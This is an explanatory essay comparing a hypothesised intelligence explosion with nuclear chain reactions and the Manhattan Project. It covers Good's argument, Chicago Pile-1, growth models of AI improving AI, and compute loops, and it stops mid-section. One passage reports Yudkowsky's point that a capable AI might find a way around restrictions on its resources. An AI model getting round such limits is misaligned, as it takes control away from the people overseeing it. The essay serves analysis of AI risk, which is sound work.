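# The Intelligence Explosion Compared with the Development of Nuclear Weapons

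## What is an intelligence explosion, and why is it compared with nuclear weapons?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid rise in machine intelligence that begins when AI systems become good enough to design better AI systems. Each new system would help build a more capable successor, and machines could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before people had time to adjust. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. For decades it remained speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build, but it has become a practical concern because AI companies now use AI in their own research.

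People who take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously often compare it with nuclear weapons, partly because the word "explosion" suggests a process that feeds on its own products, as a nuclear detonation does. They also make the comparison because the atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a dangerous technology whose makers knew in advance how much it would matter, and humanity has so far survived it. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on which part of nuclear history one considers.

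### Good's argument

Good was not the first to think along these lines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes Turing's remark of 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and finds an early form of Good's own argument in 1959. The version that later writers quote is a single paragraph of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about neural networks and the physical basis of meaning. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

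1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed the machine itself, it could design something better than itself.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, so the step repeats.
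5. Human intelligence ends up far behind.

Good did not state the fourth step. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback loops, describes that step, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

Up to the third step, the argument is nearly true by definition, because Good defines the machine as surpassing any person at all intellectual activities, and designing machines is one of them. A minor objection is that Good compares the machine with a single person, whereas large teams build computers, but copies of the machine could form a team of their own. A more serious objection is that repeating the step might not cause an explosion. The improvements might shrink with every round, or each round might take longer than the last, and then machine intelligence would increase only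 slowly. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow but gave no argument against this possibility.

He had been more careful three years earlier. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, leaving the world with computers that were merely "fantastically useful", and thought it only "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. The editor of the volume added a note in brackets: some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

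The argument also assumes that someone can build the first ultraintelligent machine, and Good defended this assumption by reasoning about cost. He wrote in 1962 that once engineers could build a machine with as much potential as a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby by spending many times more, and a baby Newton by adding a little to that. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In 1965 he used similar reasoning against B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no need to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor bargain, but he thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. In his view, Bowden had overlooked the intelligence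 explosion that would follow.

Good's forecasts of when an ultraintelligent machine would be built were wrong. His earlier essay guessed 1978, and his later one said it was more likely than not before the end of the twentieth century. His description of the machine has held up much better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, trained by positive and negative reinforcement, with a strong command of ordinary language. The failed forecasts suggest that he underestimated how hard the engineering would be, but they don't weaken the five steps, since none of them includes a date.

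Good famously concluded that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage often omit this condition. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis of how AI might speed up its own development, quotes the paragraph but stops just before it. The omission matters because the condition raises the problem of safety without solving it. Good expected the machine to provide the method of control, but people could trust that method only if the machine were already honest and cooperative, which is much of what the method was meant to ensure. He did not explain how to make a machine docile.

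The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so it was not mainly a warning. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He conceded that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant.

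### Fast progress and explosive progress

*Superintelligence*, the modern word for roughly what Good called ultraintelligence, means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that rebrands artificial intelligence as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). In a US government document, the phrase may therefore refer only to ordinary AI.

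*Recursive self-improvement* is the feedback loop in which AI helps to build its more capable successors, with or without human help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* deliberately defines the term broadly, applying it even where humans still do almost all of the work, and whether a system rewrites its own files or builds an entirely new system. Under this definition, the gains may escalate, only speed up research by some multiple, or fizzle out.

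*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Good's argument starts at the end of that period, when an ultraintelligent machine already exists. A feedback loop could start much sooner, since an AI skilled at AI research can improve its successors even if it is bad at everything else. On this view, the explosion would produce superintelligence instead of starting with it, as it does in Good's argument.

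An intelligence explosion differs from merely fast progress in two ways. First, AI itself drives the improvement. If AI improves quickly because companies buy more chips and hire more people, the improvement may be dramatic, but it is not an intelligence explosion. Second, the pace keeps increasing. Suppose AI assistants make a laboratory three times as productive, so that it completes ten years of ordinary progress in three years and four months. If the next ten years' worth also takes three years and four months, the laboratory has had a one-off speed-up. In an explosion, each successive ten years' worth takes less time than the last, because the improved AI has made the research itself more productive.

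According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, progress jumps when AI first takes over the research. It then keeps accelerating only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, because the next round can then draw on more than twice the resources. If the return is smaller, progress slows down again. There is no agreed speed at which progress counts as an "explosion". In a 1962 footnote, Good described the pace as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

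In late 2026, AI is helping to build better AI, with people still involved. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Anthropic is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, largely because of help from AI. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.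 Amodei now wants the law to impose speed limits that would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026). Using AI to help improve AI is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but a doubled pace does not by itself show whether the pace will keep rising, as an explosion would require.

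### How the bomb works, and how it came about

The nucleus of a uranium atom can split when a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei, strikes it. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy for the weight of material involved, but a nucleus is so small that the energy from one fission is useless. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the gap between one split nucleus and a useful quantity at more than twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of more than a hundred billion billion.

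A chain reaction closes that gap. Each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If every fission leads to two more, the number of fissions doubles with each generation. After eighty doublings it reaches about 10²⁴, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

Some neutrons escape through the surface of the lump before they split a nucleus, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction in a given arrangement. Squeezing the metal or surrounding it with something that reflects neutrons lowers the amount needed. Physicists describe the balance between fission and neutron losses with the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.

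The simplest atomic bomb keeps two pieces of uranium apart, each too small to sustain a chain reaction, and then fires one at the other down a barrel. The reaction must then be fast. Ord explains that a bomb relying on slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat of the reaction would drive the uranium apart before much of it had split. A real chain reaction can therefore stop itself long before it has a large effect.

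The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, while living in Britain, and kept the idea secret because he saw its military uses. He had no material that would sustain one. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium undergoes fission, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in August 1939, but the American effort then made little progress for three years under a small, badly run committee. The United States made a major commitment in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge of what became known as the Manhattan Project and the work received top wartime priority. That December a team in Chicago achieved the first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction in the reactor Chicago Pile-1.

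The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. It used two more bombs to destroy Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. According to Ord, a working weapon came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, with serious funding only in the last three. The American monopoly lasted until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. States took almost another two decades to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

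### Three things that "like nuclear weapons" can mean

Someone who compares an intelligence explosion to nuclear weapons may be thinking of a nuclear chain reaction. In this comparison, improvements in AI lead to further improvements just as neutrons release more neutrons, perhaps with a threshold below which little happens and above which change is sudden and rapid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar comparison when he uses "controlled detonation" to describe an intelligence explosion whose starting conditions someone has set so that people survive it. So does the animation at the top of Parekh's essay, in which Amodei lowers control rods, which absorb neutrons to restrain a nuclear reactor, into a loop of AI automation.

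The comparison may instead be with the project that built the bomb. It then concerns human and industrial questions, such as how much money and labour the work took, how well the scientists could foresee the result, and how long they kept it from their rivals. Ord recommends studying the case because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, which makes it something of a natural experiment, but he warns against using it as a guide to how AI will develop. Writing in 2022, he noted that companies might take the place of national programmes and that the world was not on the brink of total war, so he hoped AI would avoid the same arms-race dynamic. He was right about companies, but his hope looks weaker now that Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

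The final level of comparison is with the rivalry that followed the bomb and the arms control that grew up around it. The question at this level is whether hostile governments can live with a dangerous technology, check on one another and keep agreements. Good was already thinking about this in 1962. He wanted the United Nations eventually to control a single ultraintelligent machine, because he feared that several would come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he optimistically supposed that the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

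These comparisons can give different answers to the same question about AI, such as how sudden an intelligence explosion would be. The reaction in a bomb is over in about a millionth of a second, the project took six and a half years, and the rivalry has lasted about eight decades so far. Someone can also accept one comparison without accepting the others. AI research might compound only weakly while governments race each other as hard as the superpowers did, or it might compound rapidly inside one company before any government notices. Proof that AI improves AI in the way that neutrons breed neutrons would not show whether a treaty could restrain it. Similarly, the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is no evidence about how fast a machine can redesign itself.

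## Is AI that improves AI like a nuclear chain reaction?

A nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depending on its multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If k is 0.5, a thousand fissions lead to 500, then 250, and the reaction soon ends. If k is exactly 1, the reaction just sustains itself, and physicists call the arrangement critical. If k is above 1, the reaction grows. Writers on AI have borrowed k to ask whether each improvement in AI leads to more or less than one further improvement of similar size. Their most common example is the first nuclear reactor, which its builders took only just past the critical point.

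### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in the autumn of 1942, in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. It was a pile of some 45,000 graphite blocks, with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide in alternate layers. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium nuclei. Each new layer raised k because a smaller share of the neutrons escaped. Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, kept k down while people worked.

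Even when k is below 1, a pile contains some neutrons, because uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. Each stray neutron starts a chain that dies out after producing, on average, 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting the first. That is 2 when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.99, so the number of neutrons in the pile settles at a higher level as k approaches 1. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, lists the activity at the centre as the layers went up: 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. He divided the square of the pile's effective radius by these counts and plotted the result, which would reach zero where the count became infinite. Extending the curve to zero gave layer 56, and the team stopped at layer 57.

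The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes the test on 2 December. Physicist George Weil drew the last cadmium rod out in stages, and after each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. Shortly before noon, an automatic safety rod that had been set to trip too early slammed into the pile, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 p.m. he had Weil pull the rod out another foot and announced that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb". In the usual account, the neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold rise. The power reached only about half a watt. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

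Some of these details are uncertain. Fermi reported that the intensity doubled about every minute, but he also gave the "relaxation time" as two minutes, which usually means the time to grow about 2.7-fold. The accepted time for the start of the self-sustaining reaction is now 3:36, only 17 minutes before the shutdown. On any of these figures, the people in the room had minutes to react.

### Why half a per cent matters

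They had that time because a small minority of the neutrons are delayed. More than 99 per cent of the neutrons from fission are prompt, meaning that they appear almost instantly. The rest come from fragments of the split nucleus, which may take seconds or even a minute to release them. DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* (1993), part of a Department of Energy handbook, gives the delayed share as 0.65 per cent for uranium-235, the kind of uranium that slow neutrons split. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), from the same handbook, gives their average delay as 12.5 seconds. That is so much longer than the life of a prompt neutron that the delayed neutrons largely determine the average generation time, the time from one fission to the next, which is about 0.08 seconds (0.0065 × 12.5).

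When k is only slightly above 1, the time a reaction takes to grow 2.7-fold is the generation time divided by (k − 1), and the doubling time is about 0.7 times that. In Chicago Pile-1, the generation time was 0.08 seconds and k was 1.0006, so the reaction grew 2.7-fold in about 135 seconds, close to Fermi's two minutes. It doubled in about 95 seconds. If every neutron had been prompt, a generation in graphite would have lasted about a thousandth of a second, and the reaction would have doubled roughly every second at the same k.

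| | k | Generation time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | 1.0006 | 0.08 seconds | about 95 seconds |
| The same k with prompt neutrons only | 1.0006 | 0.001 seconds | about 1 second |
| An atomic bomb | about 2 | 10 billionths of a second | about 10 billionths of a second |

Prompt generations are even shorter in reactors that use water instead of graphite. The DOE handbook puts them at a ten-thousandth of a second or less. *Lecture 19 notes*, from a BYU course on reactors, works through a similar case in which k is 1.001. With prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would grow 117-fold in a second, which the notes call "far too rapid to control", but delayed neutrons reduce that growth to 1.2 per cent.

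Delayed neutrons slow a reaction only while the reaction depends on them. In Chicago Pile-1 the prompt neutrons alone had a k of about 0.994, so their chains kept dying out and the delayed neutrons had to start new ones. Fermi found that with a control rod one centimetre out from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. But if k rises above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, a state physicists call prompt critical. A margin of about 0.65 per cent separates a reactor that a person can control by hand from one that changes too fast for anyone to respond. The margin depends on the material, and for plutonium-239 it is only 0.21 per cent.

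Bomb designers go far past that margin. They use fast neutrons, with no graphite to slow them, and push k to around 2. For some time nobody had enough enriched material even to study such reactions. According to Malenfant's *Experiments with the Dragon Machine*, physicists first ran chain reactions on prompt neutrons alone in early 1945, more than two years after the Chicago test.

### Yudkowsky's argument from the pile

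Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the pile as an example in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought a sudden takeoff unlikely. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents the pile as a counterexample to the intuition that a process which repeats the same step should behave smoothly. The reaction settles down when k is 0.9994 but keeps growing when k is 1.0006, and adding a 57th layer of bricks can make that difference. Someone who assumed that the extra layer would change little could have caused a disaster in Chicago.

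This is mathematically correct. A small, steady change in inputs can completely change a system's behaviour, so steady growth in spending or computing power does not guarantee steady growth in what AI can do. However, the actual pile gave more warning than the story suggests. The count nearly tripled between layers 51 and 54, so anyone watching would have known that something was changing. But without understanding k, they could not have known that the count would soon stop levelling off at all.

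The argument also shows only that such thresholds can exist. Readers of the 2008 essay pointed out that Fermi could calculate the threshold from a precise theory, while Yudkowsky had no comparable model of AI. One thought the story made a sudden takeoff plausible but could not put numbers on it. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he wrote in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy and was using the pile as a simple process to start from.

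That paper uses k to separate three views of what happens when AI does AI research:

- k below 1, the "intelligence fizzle". Each gain in performance takes exponentially more work than the last, so an AI that tries to improve itself soon stalls.
- k slightly above 1, the "intelligence combustion". AI speeds up the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and people have some chance to react.
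- Prompt k well above 1, the "intelligence explosion". An AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and each gain quickly pays for the next.

Yudkowsky also imagines the pile with a k of 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone and says it would double every tenth of a second. That implies a neutron generation of about a ten-thousandth of a second, which is shorter than is usual in graphite. With a more typical generation time, the imagined pile would double more slowly, but still much faster than the real one.

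In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his institute colleague Nate Soares (2025) return to the pile. They note that the experiment took place inside a major city with no containment building, and argue that it ended well because Fermi understood the process. He knew about prompt and delayed neutrons, and raised k just past 1, by less than 0.65 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. They concede that Fermi could have been wrong, and cite the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which had three times the expected yield because of a reaction its designers had missed.

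The historical record mostly supports them. The U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, reproduces measurements of delayed neutrons from May 1942, seven months before the test. But those measurements put the delayed share at 1.0 per cent, give or take 0.2, so the physicists thought the margin was wider than it is. They had also misjudged how large the pile needed to be. Measurements during construction showed them that it would become critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi could not have gone the further 0.65 per cent by pulling the rod out, because k was only 1.0006 with every rod removed. The pile was safe largely because the team kept measuring and stopped adding layers in time. The team also had safeguards, including a man with an axe ready to cut the rope that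 held up an emergency rod, and three others ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution.

### What corresponds to k, neutrons and uranium?

Improvements to AI differ from one another, unlike neutrons, which are identical and can be counted with a detector. An AI also cannot apply the same improvement to the same piece of code twice. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky suggested looking at improvements broadly enough to ignore these differences, and then asking how many further improvements the average one triggers. In this analogy, improvements correspond to neutrons and k is a kind of return on research. Suppose one improvement makes AI 10 per cent better at research, and this leads to a further gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Here k is one half, and the gains add up to about 20 per cent, so the AI improves itself without causing an intelligence explosion.

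It is harder to find a counterpart for the uranium. One candidate is compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Another is the stock of undiscovered improvements, which research uses up as a reactor uses up fuel. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, chooses intelligence itself: people add intelligence to a "pile of intelligence", and little happens until it reaches a critical level. (Grace separates this analogy from the jump in explosive power that the bomb brought, which was a different kind of discontinuity.)

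If compute is like uranium, adding more of it might never be enough to start an intelligence explosion. *Neutronic Reactor* (Fermi, 1955), a patent Fermi shared with Leo Szilard, warns that building larger piles without knowing k in advance is "an expensive gamble". Some mixtures would have a k below 1 even at infinite size, so no amount of uranium would sustain a reaction. Fine uranium oxide powder in pure graphite would reach a k of only about 0.785. Gathering the oxide into lumps raised k to about 1.04 because fewer neutrons were lost. Similarly, if the returns to AI research are too low, no quantity of chips would start an explosion, but a better way of using the same chips might.

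A deeper problem is that a pile has two variables, while simple models of self-improvement have one. In a pile, the uranium and its arrangement set k, and the number of neutrons grows. The neutrons do not add uranium, so their current number does not affect whether the pile will run away. In the simplest models of self-improvement, intelligence is the only variable. It grows and also produces its own growth, so there is no separate material for anyone to build up to a critical size. Grace's version has this difficulty because what people accumulate is also what multiplies.

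Fire may be a better comparison. A fire produces the heat that ignites its next piece of fuel, so as its heat grows, it can ignite fuel that it couldn't before. A match goes out against a damp log, but a large enough blaze dries the log and burns it. Fermi also used fire to explain the chain reaction in a 1952 newspaper article, which the U.S. Department of Energy reprints. He compared the pile to a heap of rubbish that catches fire, and the cadmium rods to a pipe of cold water running through it.

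The two-variable objection holds for an idealised pile but is weaker for a working reactor, where the heat of the reaction can change k. Engineers can design a reactor so that overheating lowers k, which steadies the reaction. In AI research, k could plausibly move either way. It would rise as more capable AI took over more of the work and fall as easy discoveries ran out. If the first effect is stronger, crossing the threshold would be more dangerous than it was in Chicago, because k would keep rising on its own after people stopped adding to the loop.

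Yudkowsky points to another difference that makes AI look more dangerous. Uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out, but a capable AI pursuing a goal might find a way around a restriction on its resources, as a firm would with any obstacle.

### What would stop it, or slow it down?

A bomb's chain reaction stops itself because the heat drives the uranium apart, which lets more neutrons escape until k falls below 1. The Hiroshima bomb blew itself apart after less than 2 per cent of its uranium had split. Designers surround the core with heavy metal partly to hold it together for a few more generations of fission, since the last few doublings release most of the energy.

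AI research could also run short of chips, electricity or new ideas, but that would be more like a fire running out of fuel than a bomb flying apart. The closest counterpart to the bomb's limit would be governments or companies shutting the research down after AI caused early harm. That would depend on people's choices, whereas the expansion of hot metal does not. Any limit would also protect people only if it were low enough. The fraction of uranium that split over Hiroshima was enough to destroy the city, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hope that some limit will make AI safe to the idea that a bullet must be harmless because its speed is finite.

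Delayed neutrons suggest how a feedback loop might stay slow enough to control. In Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, an AI is "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. The factories are then the slow part of the loop, as delayed neutrons are in a reactor. The people in AI research could also be seen as a slow part, because they choose the experiments, check the results and approve the next training run. Yudkowsky doesn't make this argument himself.

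Suppose that each improvement leads on average to 1.05 others. AI finds and tests 0.95 of these by itself within a day, and the other 0.10 need human work that takes months. Because each improvement leads to fewer than one quick improvement, the quick ones cannot sustain themselves, and the slow ones set the pace of growth. If further automation raises the number of quick improvements from 0.95 to 1.01, growth no longer depends on the slow ones and can happen on a timescale of days. Automating a little more of the research could therefore change the pace abruptly even while people were still doing useful work, so their involvement would not prove that they were slowing the process down.

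Human steps could also slow AI improvement more than delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction. Most neutrons in a reactor are released without delay, but a company can make every improvement wait for a review, so no generation can be shorter than the review, whatever the value of k. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one works this way. However, the delay in uranium is a physical property of the fission fragments, while a company can drop a review when it believes a rival is catching up.

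## How fast could an intelligence explosion go?

The speed of a feedback loop depends on how much each cycle adds and how long it takes. In a reactor, delayed neutrons lengthen the cycle enough for a person to work the controls. In AI research, a cycle might be a training run of several months or a software change that takes minutes. Economists and computer scientists have modeled the AI feedback loop with simple equations. The results range from a burst of progress that soon fades to growth that becomes infinite by a fixed date, depending on a few uncertain numbers.

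### The standard growth model

Let A stand for the capability of AI. The usual model is a single equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

The left side is the rate at which A rises. On the right, k is a constant that sets the overall pace (unrelated to the neutron multiplication factor), and r describes how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest.

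The effect of r is easiest to see in the doubling times. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it:

| r | Each doubling takes | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 per cent longer than the last | slower than exponential |
| 1 | as long as the last | exponential |
| 1.2 | 13 per cent less time than the last | infinite at a finite date |
| 2 | half as long as the last | infinite at a finite date |

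When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months, and A reaches infinity after about 7.7 years. Mathematicians call the point where A becomes infinite a singularity, and growth that reaches one is called singular growth.

Few if any people who use the equation expect a real quantity to become infinite. They take the date of the singularity as the latest point by which something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips or data, must have slowed growth. The equation could still describe a long stretch of the growth before then, just as an exponential curve describes the early spread of a disease before it runs out of people to infect.

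### Where r comes from

Many recent estimates of r start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents crowding. Twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find as A rises. With a fixed number of human researchers, β keeps growth below exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to growth in the number of researchers.

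AI changes this because it can supply the research labour itself. Suppose that AI does research as well as people do, and let A measure its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of each chip. If C is the amount of compute available, research labour is L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays roughly constant, this is the standard model with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one. Tom Davidson and co-authors based a 2026 working paper on this approach. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the result is a labour explosion, since the AI becomes cheaper to run but no more intelligent. That makes it something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on raising its intelligence.

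Researchers often avoid measuring λ and β separately. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that they instead divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Confusingly, Davidson also calls this ratio r. In steady growth it equals λ/β, not 1 + λ − β, but both pass 1 when λ equals β.

Estimates of the ratio are close enough to 1 that their ranges include values on both sides of it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. It also cites Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 estimate that each doubling of thinking effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

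A ratio of 1.2 implies a slower start than the word "explosion" suggests. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, values invented to give that ratio, then r is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. At that rate, efficiency has to rise a thousandfold before the doubling time halves. With the same λ, each doubling would take about 26 per cent less time than the last at the top of the range and 87 per cent more at the bottom, where progress would keep slowing. The evidence therefore leaves open whether AI research would speed up or slow down after AI took it over.

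### Why the length of each cycle matters

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, because each new system must be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next one. Toby Ord, who also wrote the 2022 study of the bomb's development, works out the consequences in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026).

Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A can reach infinity by a certain date only if AI completes infinitely many cycles before then. This requires the generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. The sum of the improvements must also have no upper limit. Ord proves that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for singular growth.

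Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. An AI with those generation times would therefore have a finite capability on every date, even if it multiplied its capability by 2^A in every cycle. Another AI might add only 1, then ½, then ⅓ to its capability, but if its generation times shrank slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, its capability would become infinite in a finite time. Singular growth thus depends much more on how quickly the cycles shorten than on how much each one achieves.

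The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of doubling it. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so all the doublings finish within four years.

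Now suppose that no cycle can be shorter than three months:

| Years elapsed | Speed if cycles keep shrinking | Speed if no cycle is under three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times the original | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times |

The two cases are identical for the first three years and nine months. After that, the floor holds growth at four doublings, or a 16-fold rise, each year. This growth is exponential and has no singularity, but each year still brings as much progress as eight years did at the original pace.

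Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that a round of AI improvement can take. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson considered an AI that keeps making its own training faster, but they did not suggest that it could do so indefinitely. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced human work, settle into much faster exponential growth, and eventually level off at some limit of hardware, algorithms or data.

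None of this makes an intelligence explosion safe. Even if AI made research ten times faster and never sped it up further, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

An intelligence explosion could be hard to recognise from growth rates alone. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, the standard equation would suggest an approaching singularity, yet the same pattern could continue forever without one. A finite run of data cannot distinguish the two cases unless the form of the equation is already known. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require frontier labs to report their generation times as well as their results.

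### Three loops with different owners

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, distinguishes three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI designs better training methods and algorithms. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots take over all the work of producing chips, from mining to building the factories. The table gives the paper's rough estimates. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

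| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance with the earlier loops included | Room to raise effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to refit factories and print chips | 65% | 75% | a further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 90% | a further 10⁵-fold |

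The chances rise down the table because the slower loops depend less on finding new ideas. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many new robots, and more than twice as many if their design also improves. The percentages are judgements, and they leave out war, regulation and other human interference.

The software loop has by far the shortest delays. It has room to grow 10¹²-fold, which is about 40 doublings. When the analysis appeared, effective training compute was doubling about every three months, and at that pace 40 doublings would take ten years. The same analysis puts the theoretical maximum at about a hundred times that pace, or one doubling a day, which would take less than six weeks. Nobody knows how close to that maximum a real software explosion would come.

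The loops also differ in who would hold the resulting power. A software explosion would be the fastest kind and would involve the fewest people. It would probably begin in the United States and favour whoever owned the leading algorithms and the chips to run them, perhaps a single company. If progress also needed better chips, the owners would have to share power with the semiconductor industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that needed the whole industrial base would spread power even more widely, and could favour China or the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser regulation.

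More than one kind of intelligence explosion could happen, one after another. In one scenario in the analysis, a rapid software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain, and slower growth follows as AI moves into chips and factories. In another, the software and chip technology loops never accelerate by themselves. Progress continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until robots can expand the industrial base, and then becomes extremely fast.

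### Would scarce compute and slow experiments hold it back?

The main objection to the software loop is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers grows much faster than the supply of chips, so the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

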